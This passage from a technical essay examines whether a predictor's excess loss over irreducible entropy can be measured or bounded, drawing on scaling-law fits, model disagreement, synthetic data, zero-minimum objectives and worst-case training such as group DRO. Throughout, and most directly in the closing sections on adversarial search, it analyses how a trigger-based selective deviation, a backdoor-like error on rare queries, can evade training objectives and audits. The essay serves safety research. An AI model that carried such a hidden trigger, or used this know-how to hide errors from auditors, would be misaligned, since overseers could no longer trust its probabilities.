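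E itself also falls as the amount of preceding text grows. Shannon thought that the entropy per character leveled off after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues gave four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, up to about 10,000 characters of web text, and the loss was still falling slowly at that length. The results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, though the decline is much slower than early data suggested. A model that ignores everything more than 1,000 characters back could be nearly optimal on short passages but have a substantial excess loss on long ones.

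Zhong and colleagues also estimated entropy without using a model's loss. They treated a story as a tree in which the text splits into at most K parts, and each part splits again, down to single tokens. If every way of splitting is equally likely, the entropy of the tree at K = 4 is about 2.5 nats per token. The 0.06 nats between this estimate and Llama's loss can't be taken as Llama's excess, because the theory leaves out grammar and word choice, and the researchers chose K = 4 for these stories based on splits made by language models. The close match suggests that a story's structure accounts for much of its entropy, but it doesn't give a bound on E.

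### Extrapolating to an infinitely large model

The most common way to estimate E is to train many models of different sizes and fit the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As both grow without limit, the last two terms vanish, leaving E. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the remainder as the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model. This interpretation is correct only if an infinitely large network of the same type could match the data distribution exactly. If it couldn't, the fitted E would include some excess loss, and estimates of ε would be too low.

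The best-known fit comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models and then a large one called Chinchilla. They reported an E of 1.69 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published figure, refitted the formula and got 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and it had produced confidence intervals for some quantities so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

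Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model of that size, the two fits give:

| Nats per token | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Excess from limited size | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Excess from limited data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total excess ε | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |

By Pinsker's inequality, the average shift in the next token's probabilities could be as large as 34 percentage points under the first fit and 28 under the second. The two values of E differ by 0.12 nats, and that much uncertainty in ε would by itself allow a shift of 25 points. The refit's standard error for E is 0.03 nats, which corresponds to a shift of 12 points. To guarantee an average shift of at most one point, ε must be no more than 0.0002 nats, which is 1/150 of that standard error.

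The standard error is also valid only if the fitting procedure has found the right curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for other curves that fit the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure found. They used four sets of training runs, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3. Within each set, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given low loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

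Their artificial example shows how a fit can go wrong. They generated ten noisy data points from a curve whose decline slows partway but which has no floor, so the true E is zero. They found every curve of the standard form, with compute as the only variable, that fitted within 1 percent of the best. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these curves predicted losses between 0.12 and 0.24, while the formula that generated the data gives 0.045. A curve of the standard form can fit a slowdown by including a floor, even if the true curve has none. A developer who subtracted that floor from a measured loss would underestimate ε.

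Real data show similar difficulties. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula closely matches the runs it was fitted to, but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute grows. The formula is also one of several candidates, as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) acknowledges. Kaplan and colleagues proposed an earlier one in 2020 that has no constant term, so it implies an E of zero.

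Henighan and colleagues also used no constant for language, and wrote that its entropy could not be meaningfully estimated even with the largest models then available. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, they got nearly the same E from fitting the loss against model size (3.12 nats per token) as from fitting it against compute (3.13). By the first fit, a model with a billion parameters would have an excess of about 0.02 nats per token, or 4 nats per image. For math problems generated by a computer program, however, the two fits gave 0.28 and 0.14.

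Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recently estimated E for language at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. They used web pages from August 2026 so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. At 4.79 bytes per token, the range is about 1.25 to 1.60 nats per token. Its width of 0.35 nats is nearly three times the gap between the two Chinchilla fits, and an excess that large would allow an average shift of up to 42 points.

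### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between models can reveal part of their excess loss. Suppose one model gives a fair coin a 60 percent chance of heads and another gives it 40 percent. Each has an excess loss of 0.020 nats. Averaging their log probabilities and rescaling gives 50 percent, which removes the whole excess. But if both models give heads 60 percent, the average is also 60 percent, so combining them reveals none of the excess.

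Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the part that averaging removes "visible" and the rest "invisible". The visible part is easy to measure and doesn't depend on E. The invisible part includes every error the models have in common, and its estimated size depends on the value assumed for E. In the Qwen family, a tenfold increase in model size lowers the visible part by about 24 percent and the estimated invisible part by about 47 percent, so the part measurable from disagreement should be a larger share of the excess in larger models.

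Disagreement also varies between tokens. In another model family, Pythia, disagreement fell more slowly with model size on hard-to-predict tokens, so those tokens accounted for a growing share of it. Larger models may therefore have a larger share of their visible error on difficult predictions, where an average over all tokens partly hides it.

The models need to be as independent as possible. Copies that split late in training disagreed much less than models trained separately, so comparing them reveals less of the excess. Even separately trained models can learn the same mistake from the same data, and comparing them wouldn't expose a selective deviation they all share.

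### Data with a known optimum

If researchers write the program that generates the data, they can calculate the correct probabilities and measure ε directly. LeBrun and colleagues did this when they used one language model's output as an artificial language for training others.

Artificial data can also test whether a predictor matches a Bayesian posterior. Suppose each simulated town has its own fixed chance of rain, and every chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally common among towns. After eight rainy days out of ten, the correct forecast for the next day is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75 percent. A network trained on thousands of such towns should give the same answer, and any difference shows how far it is from the posterior.

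Knowing the correct probability for each query, and not just E, makes a predictor's excess loss much easier to measure. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance and the predictor gives it 21 percent. The excess is 0.0003 nats, which someone who knew the correct probability could calculate without waiting for any outcomes. Someone who knew only E would have to compare it with the predictor's average loss, and would need about 12 million outcomes to distinguish the excess clearly from chance.

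Some real questions also have a known optimum. The posterior gives a probability of 0 or 1 to a proven theorem or the output of a program, so E is zero on such questions and all the measured loss is excess. A developer could measure ε on arithmetic by giving the predictor 10,000 problems. But a predictor that does arithmetic perfectly can still misjudge the risk of a new drug. Similarly, one that matches the posterior in the simulated towns may not match it in a world with vastly more possible theories.

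### Objectives whose minimum is zero

Another approach is to choose a training objective that equals zero when the predictor is optimal, so that no unknown E has to be subtracted. Such objectives exist for learning a posterior. Suppose three theories could explain the data, and let w be a theory's starting weight times the probability it gave to the data. If the three values of w are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, they add up to 0.10, so the posterior probabilities are 10, 30 and 60 percent.

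With an enormous number of theories, nobody can calculate the sum, but the product for any single theory may still be easy to compute. A network can therefore learn a probability q for each theory, together with one number Z that stands for the unknown sum. Its loss on a theory is

[ln(Z · q / w)]²

This is zero for every theory only if q is the posterior. It could also give an upper bound on ε. If the logarithm is between −δ and δ for every theory, then Z is within a factor of exp(δ) of the true sum, and each q is within a factor of exp(2δ) of its correct value. The KL divergence from the posterior is then at most 2δ. Predictions are averages over theories, and averaging never increases the divergence, so the divergence between predictions is also at most 2δ. With δ = 0.005, the excess is at most 0.01 nats.

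The guarantee requires the loss to be small on every theory. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 25 and 75 percent to the first two theories and one in a million to the third, and has learned Z = 0.04. The loss on the first two is practically zero, because 0.04 · 0.25 = 0.01 and 0.04 · 0.75 = 0.03. The loss on the third is about 202. If developers evaluate the loss on theories sampled from the network itself, the third comes up about once in a million samples, so the average loss is 0.0002. Yet the network has almost ruled out the most probable theory, and its KL divergence from the posterior is 7.6 nats. If developers sampled all three theories equally often, the average loss would be 67.

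A related kind of objective penalizes answers that contradict one another. For example, the probability of rain and wind together should equal the probability of rain times the probability of wind given rain. If a predictor's answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, and an auditor can tell without knowing any of the right answers. Ordinary log loss doesn't allow such a check, because a high loss on one query may just be bad luck. But a predictor that ignored the data and reported its prior would satisfy every such rule, so the objective must also tie the answers to the data.

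LawZero's Requirement 3.34 rules out such a predictor by requiring an objective that is zero only at the posterior. In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues don't construct such an objective, but they sketch a possible structure with two parts. The first would learn explanations from the data, and the second would extend them to predictions about the future without letting those predictions change the explanations. They don't specify the loss for either part, and they leave measuring the error from limited compute to future work.

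They also suggest asking the predictor about the posterior, for example whether the posterior probability of a certain harm is below 5 percent. The prior and the data determine whether such a statement is true, so if the predictor gives it a 60 percent chance of being true, that reflects limited computation, not uncertainty about the world. Such an answer could warn users about a particular query. However, the same network would produce both the forecast and the assessment of it, so a theory missing from one may also be missing from the other.

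Developers who had the objective LawZero requires would still have to choose which queries to evaluate it on. A result of zero on a billion queries would show that the predictor matches the posterior on those queries, but it would not rule out a selective deviation whose trigger appears in none of them.

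## Can training for the worst case stop error from gathering on rare queries?

Developers can change the training objective so that a few large errors raise it more than many small ones. This can limit errors on groups of queries that developers can name or that appear often enough in the training data. It does nothing about errors caused by a trigger that nobody has thought of and no training query contains.

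### Three kinds of worst case

Ordinary training minimizes an average over the query distribution π. Worst-case training, which researchers call distributionally robust optimization (DRO), minimizes the highest average under any distribution in some chosen set. Write D(x) again for the KL divergence on query x. Three versions are common:

- The worst-group objective is the highest average divergence in any of several groups of queries that developers define in advance.
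- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average divergence over the worst fraction α of queries.
- The third objective is the highest average divergence under any query distribution π′ with KL(π′‖π) ≤ r. These distributions form a "KL ball" of radius r around π.

Checking every distribution in a KL ball is impossible, but the worst case has a formula with a single unknown, λ:

worst case = minimum over λ > 0 of [λ · r + λ · ln Σₓ π(x) · exp(D(x)/λ)]

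The inequality that limited a goal's gain under a divergence budget also shows that, for any λ, no distribution in the ball can have an average D(x) above the bracket. At the λ that minimizes the bracket, the distribution we get by multiplying each query's frequency by exp(D(x)/λ) and rescaling reaches this bound. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) derives the same exponential tilting for the chance that an outcome falls below a threshold. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) uses similar duality to turn the problem into a convex program that standard software can solve.

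To compare the objectives, suppose harm is certain on a group that makes up one query in 100,000. One predictor assigns harm a probability of one in a million on that group and answers all other queries perfectly. Another has the same average excess loss, but spread evenly over all queries.

| Objective | Error on one group (nats) | Error spread evenly (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all queries | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
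| CVaR, worst 1 percent | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| KL ball, radius 4.6 nats | 6.4 | 0.00014 |
| Worst group, if developers named this group | 13.8 | 0.00014 |

A radius of 4.6 nats (ln 100) is just enough to move all the weight onto a group that makes up 1 percent of queries. The same radius can raise the one-in-100,000 group's share to 46 percent, which is why the KL ball penalizes the concentrated error so heavily.

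Suppose training succeeds, and the average excess loss over the worst fraction α of queries is at most c. Those queries contribute at most cα to the overall average, and no smaller set can contribute more. A group of frequency β below α can therefore still have an average excess loss as high as cα/β. With c = 0.01 nats and α = 1 percent, the one-in-100,000 group can average 10 nats, enough to give a harm that is certain to occur a probability of only 0.0045 percent. For groups rarer than α, a CVaR of c therefore guarantees no more than an ordinary average excess loss of cα, which is 0.0001 nats in this example.

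Applying the same bound c over the KL ball would limit the group's average to 0.01/0.46, or about 0.022 nats. This guarantee is much stronger, but developers have only a sample of queries, so they can't compute the worst case over π itself. If the sample contains no queries from the group, reweighting it can't give the group any weight.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train for the worst case over named groups because broader sets, such as a divergence ball, can lead a model to prepare for implausible distributions. Their algorithm, group DRO, keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(step size × group loss), rescales the weights to add up to one, and then updates the network by gradient descent on the weighted loss.

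Suppose a forecaster must give the same chance of rain for two towns because the queries don't name the town. A coastal town accounts for 99 percent of queries and has rain on 20 percent of days. A mountain town accounts for the other 1 percent and has rain on 80 percent of days. Ordinary training produces a forecast of 20.6 percent, which gives a loss of 0.50 nats in the coastal town and 1.31 nats in the mountain town.

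Group DRO could start from that forecast with equal weights. With a step size of 1, the first step changes the weights to 31 percent for the coast and 69 percent for the mountains. The gradient step, also of size 1 on the log-odds scale, raises the forecast to 28 percent. The next three rounds take it to 37, 45 and 52 percent. Above 50 percent, the coast has the higher loss, so its weight begins to recover. Averaged over many rounds with small steps, the forecast settles near 50 percent, where the two losses are equal. (The real algorithm estimates the losses from random examples.)

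The mountain town's excess loss falls from 0.81 to 0.19 nats, but the average over all queries rises from 0.008 to 0.19. This trade-off arises only because the forecaster can't tell the towns apart. If it could, the correct forecasts of 20 and 80 percent would minimize both objectives. Worst-group training therefore keeps the correct predictor optimal when the model has enough capacity, but it changes which imperfect predictors score well.

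For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on the algorithm's error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps and grows at least linearly with the number of groups. Keeping the same guarantee with ten times as many groups therefore takes at least 100 times as many steps. A developer who gave every possible trigger its own group would soon run out of compute.

### Why group DRO needed strong regularization

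In one of the 2019 experiments, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed one on land. After ordinary training, the network classified 97.3 percent of test photographs correctly overall, but only 60.0 percent in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues ran similar tests on identifying hair color in celebrity photographs, where blond men were rare, and on judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" were a misleading clue.

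| Accuracy in the worst group | Ordinary training | Group DRO, standard settings | Group DRO, strong regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| Hair color | 41.1% | 41.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, the networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the rare groups. The training loss was therefore close to zero in every group, which left almost no loss for the worst-group objective to reduce. The networks failed on new examples from the rare groups, which the training loss doesn't include.

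Regularization limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on large weights for the photographs and stopped training early for the sentences. Because the network could no longer fit every example, the choice of objective affected which errors remained. Regularization without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy on the photographs to 21.3 percent for birds and 37.8 percent for hair color. With both regularization and group DRO, average accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than after ordinary training.

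A further change treated small groups as if their loss were higher than measured, by an amount proportional to one over the square root of the group's size. This raised worst-group accuracy for birds to 90.5 percent. Giving rare groups a larger fixed weight was less reliable, and on the sentence pairs it gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8 percent, slightly below ordinary training.

These results are encouraging for known groups, but even the rarest group tested made up more than 0.7 percent of the training data. They also show that a low training loss on a rare group can be misleading. For example, a predictor could memorize the right answers to a few hundred safety questions and still answer a new one incorrectly.

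### Noisy groups and excess loss

By design, both towns have an irreducible loss of 0.50 nats, so their raw losses are comparable. Usually some groups are harder to predict than others, and the noisiest group then dominates a worst-group objective that uses raw loss.

Suppose one group of queries is about fair coin tosses and another is about harms that are certain to happen. The correct predictor has a loss of 0.69 nats on the coins and zero on the harms. A predictor that gives every certain harm only a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 on both, so its worst-group loss is the same. Both predictors are therefore optimal, but the safety arguments depend on the correct predictor being the only optimum.

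CVaR over individual outcomes is worse, because it can make the correct probability suboptimal. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance and the objective is the average loss over the worst 20 percent of outcomes. If the predictor reports 10 percent, the event makes up half of those outcomes and the average loss is 1.20 nats. Reporting 50 percent lowers the average to 0.69 nats. The best predictor under this objective would therefore report a 10 percent risk as 50 percent.

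*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with squared error. One quantity is always 0.1, and the other is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A learner must choose 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of both averages. The true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better compromise. But the worst raw loss is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, which favors 0.6, because most of the loss on the second quantity is noise that no estimate can remove. If we subtract the lower of the two estimates' losses on each quantity, the worst excess is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, which favors 0.3.

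Minimizing the largest excess loss can favor the worse candidate when no candidate does well on every distribution. In another of their examples, one candidate has losses of 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.9 on the second, while another has losses of slightly above 0.5 and 0.4. Most people would choose the second candidate. But a third candidate has zero loss on the first distribution, which makes the second candidate's largest excess loss slightly higher than the first's, so the objective ranks the second candidate below the first.

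Using excess loss again requires estimating the irreducible loss, now for each group separately. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) states that each group's minimal loss is usually unknown. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate it during training. Their estimates bias the gradients, but they prove that this bias can be controlled for convex problems, which don't include training neural networks.

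That minimum is also the lowest loss the model class can achieve, which may be above the irreducible loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses the same definition for groups with different medical tests on record. The lowest achievable loss for patients with additional tests is at least as low as for patients without them, even if both groups come from the same population. Zero excess loss then means that no model in the class could do better, but the answers may still be wrong.

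Small errors in these baselines can hide large errors in a predictor's answers. If a developer's estimate for a group is 0.03 nats too high, the objective counts a true excess of 0.03 nats as zero, and a predictor with that much excess can report a 1 percent risk as about one in 5,500. The objective that LawZero requires would avoid this problem, but nobody has built it yet.

### Worst-case training for language models

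In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and colleagues trained a language model on a mixture of 10 percent restaurant reviews and 90 percent news. Its perplexity (the exponential of the log loss per word) on reviews was 43, compared with 32 for a model trained only on reviews. This is a difference in log loss of 0.30 nats per word.

They first considered CVaR over individual sentences, but the worst sentences in a large collection are often garbled. An objective that protects them takes probability away from normal text, and perplexity rose above 80. So they had a program sort the sentences into ten topics and applied CVaR to the topics. As a baseline for each topic, they estimated its irreducible loss with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. Without these baselines, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict.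 The full method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training.

The baselines were crude, but an error that is the same for every topic doesn't affect which topic is worst. Developers therefore need to know only how irreducible loss differs between groups, which may be easier to find than its absolute level. Rarity was a bigger obstacle because training became unstable at small values of α. Oren and colleagues never set α below 0.2 for this reason, so their method protected the worst fifth of the data, a far larger share than one query in 100,000.

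In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) replaced the simple baseline with a neural network. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters in the ordinary way. They then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO, applied to its loss minus the reference model's loss, where the groups were 22 sources of text, such as Wikipedia and computer code. Finally, they used the average group weights from the second model's training to choose the training mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters.

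The large model had a lower loss on all 22 sources than one trained on the original mixture, and its loss on the worst source fell from 1.71 to 1.46 nats per token. General web text rose from 11 to 61 percent of the mixture, while one collection of medical papers fell from 11 to 0.5 percent. Using the second model's raw loss without the reference didn't produce the same gain in accuracy.

At 1 billion parameters, the model trained directly with group DRO had a higher loss on the worst source (2.11) than a model trained the ordinary way (1.94). Xie and colleagues suspect the optimizer is the cause, which reweights examples instead of sampling them in new proportions. They also warn that with very fine groups, the method could put all its weight on a small set of worst-case examples.

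The choice of reference model is a more serious limitation for safety. DoReMi wouldn't correct a selective deviation that both models share, because comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

Recent work has also applied group DRO after the initial training on text. *RobustDebias* (2026) uses named groups to reduce social bias, with gendered language in one group and religious terms in another. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) forms the groups automatically. As a model trains on about 14,000 reasoning problems, the method sorts them by how often the model has recently found a correct answer within eight attempts, then gives more weight to groups with persistently high loss.

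The experiments used models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The share of benchmark problems that a model solved within eight attempts was 9 to 13 percent higher than with standard reinforcement learning. A second method, which gave harder problems more attempts without increasing the total, produced similar gains. These are average results on mathematics, so they don't show how well either method protects rare groups. Automatic grouping removes the need to name the difficult queries, but the queries must still be in the training set, and a checker must be able to recognize a wrong answer.

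### LawZero's minimum weight for safety queries

Requirement 5.17 of *Safety from Honesty* has a similar aim, but it sets a minimum training weight for safety-relevant queries in advance. If that minimum is a share τ of the total weight, the average excess loss on these queries is at most ε/τ, by the same bound as for any other group. With τ at 10 percent and ε at 0.0001 nats, the bound is 0.001 nats.

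Training on a larger share of safety queries could be a large improvement. If they make up one in 10,000 queries in ordinary use, raising their share to 10 percent makes an error on them add 1,000 times as much to the loss. But error can still gather on rare safety queries. If a trigger appears in one safety query in 100,000, the queries containing it have a training weight of one in a million. If harm is certain on all of them and the predictor gives it a one-in-a-million probability, this adds 0.000014 nats to the loss, about a seventh of what ε allows.

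The set is also very broad, because it must include the harm queries for every answer whose release could change the chance of the harm. Bengio and colleagues present the requirement as a way to ensure that training covers safety-relevant outcomes. They rely on their argument about loss bands to address the pattern of errors within the set.

Developers could go further and divide the safety queries by kind of harm, then minimize the highest excess loss among the divisions. Excess loss is never negative, so the highest is zero only if every division's excess loss is zero, and the posterior would still be the unique optimum if every query had positive weight. Averaging across kinds of harm could no longer mask a mistake about one of them, but error could still gather on the rare queries within each division.

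### Searching for bad queries

Adversarial search looks for queries on which a predictor fails, including queries missing from the training data. The searcher may be a person, another AI system or an algorithm that changes a query step by step. Developers then add the failures to the training data and search again. In effect, this is worst-case training with every query as its own group, so it doesn't need a list of groups.

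The search works much better when near misses reveal something about the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a 30-digit code of zeros and ones. If each correct digit slightly changes the predictor's answer, a searcher can test the digits one at a time and find the code in about 30 trials. If only the complete code has an effect, the search takes about 500 million guesses on average, and a longer code or a cryptographic trigger would then make the search infeasible.

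A searcher also has to recognize a failure. This is easy when a language model writes instructions for a weapon, but a probability of one in a million looks the same whether it is right or badly wrong. Checking for contradictions or comparing several models won't reliably expose a consistent mistake that all the models share.

Training on the failures a search has found may not correct the others. The networks in the bird experiment fitted all 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land but still often misclassified new ones. A predictor could similarly learn the right answers to the queries the search found and keep the underlying error. Developers can check for this by leaving some of the failures out of training and testing the retrained predictor on them, but this covers only the kinds of failure the search has already found.

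All these methods require someone to name, sample or find the rare queries. CVaR and the KL ball can't give weight to a query that is missing from training, because they only raise weights already above zero. A distribution that gave weight to a missing query would have an infinite KL divergence from π. For example, the predictor whose trigger is news from 2027 or later has zero excess loss under every objective in the table, because its training data end in 2026. Developers could write test queries with invented news from 2027, but these would expose the error only if the invented news also set off the trigger.
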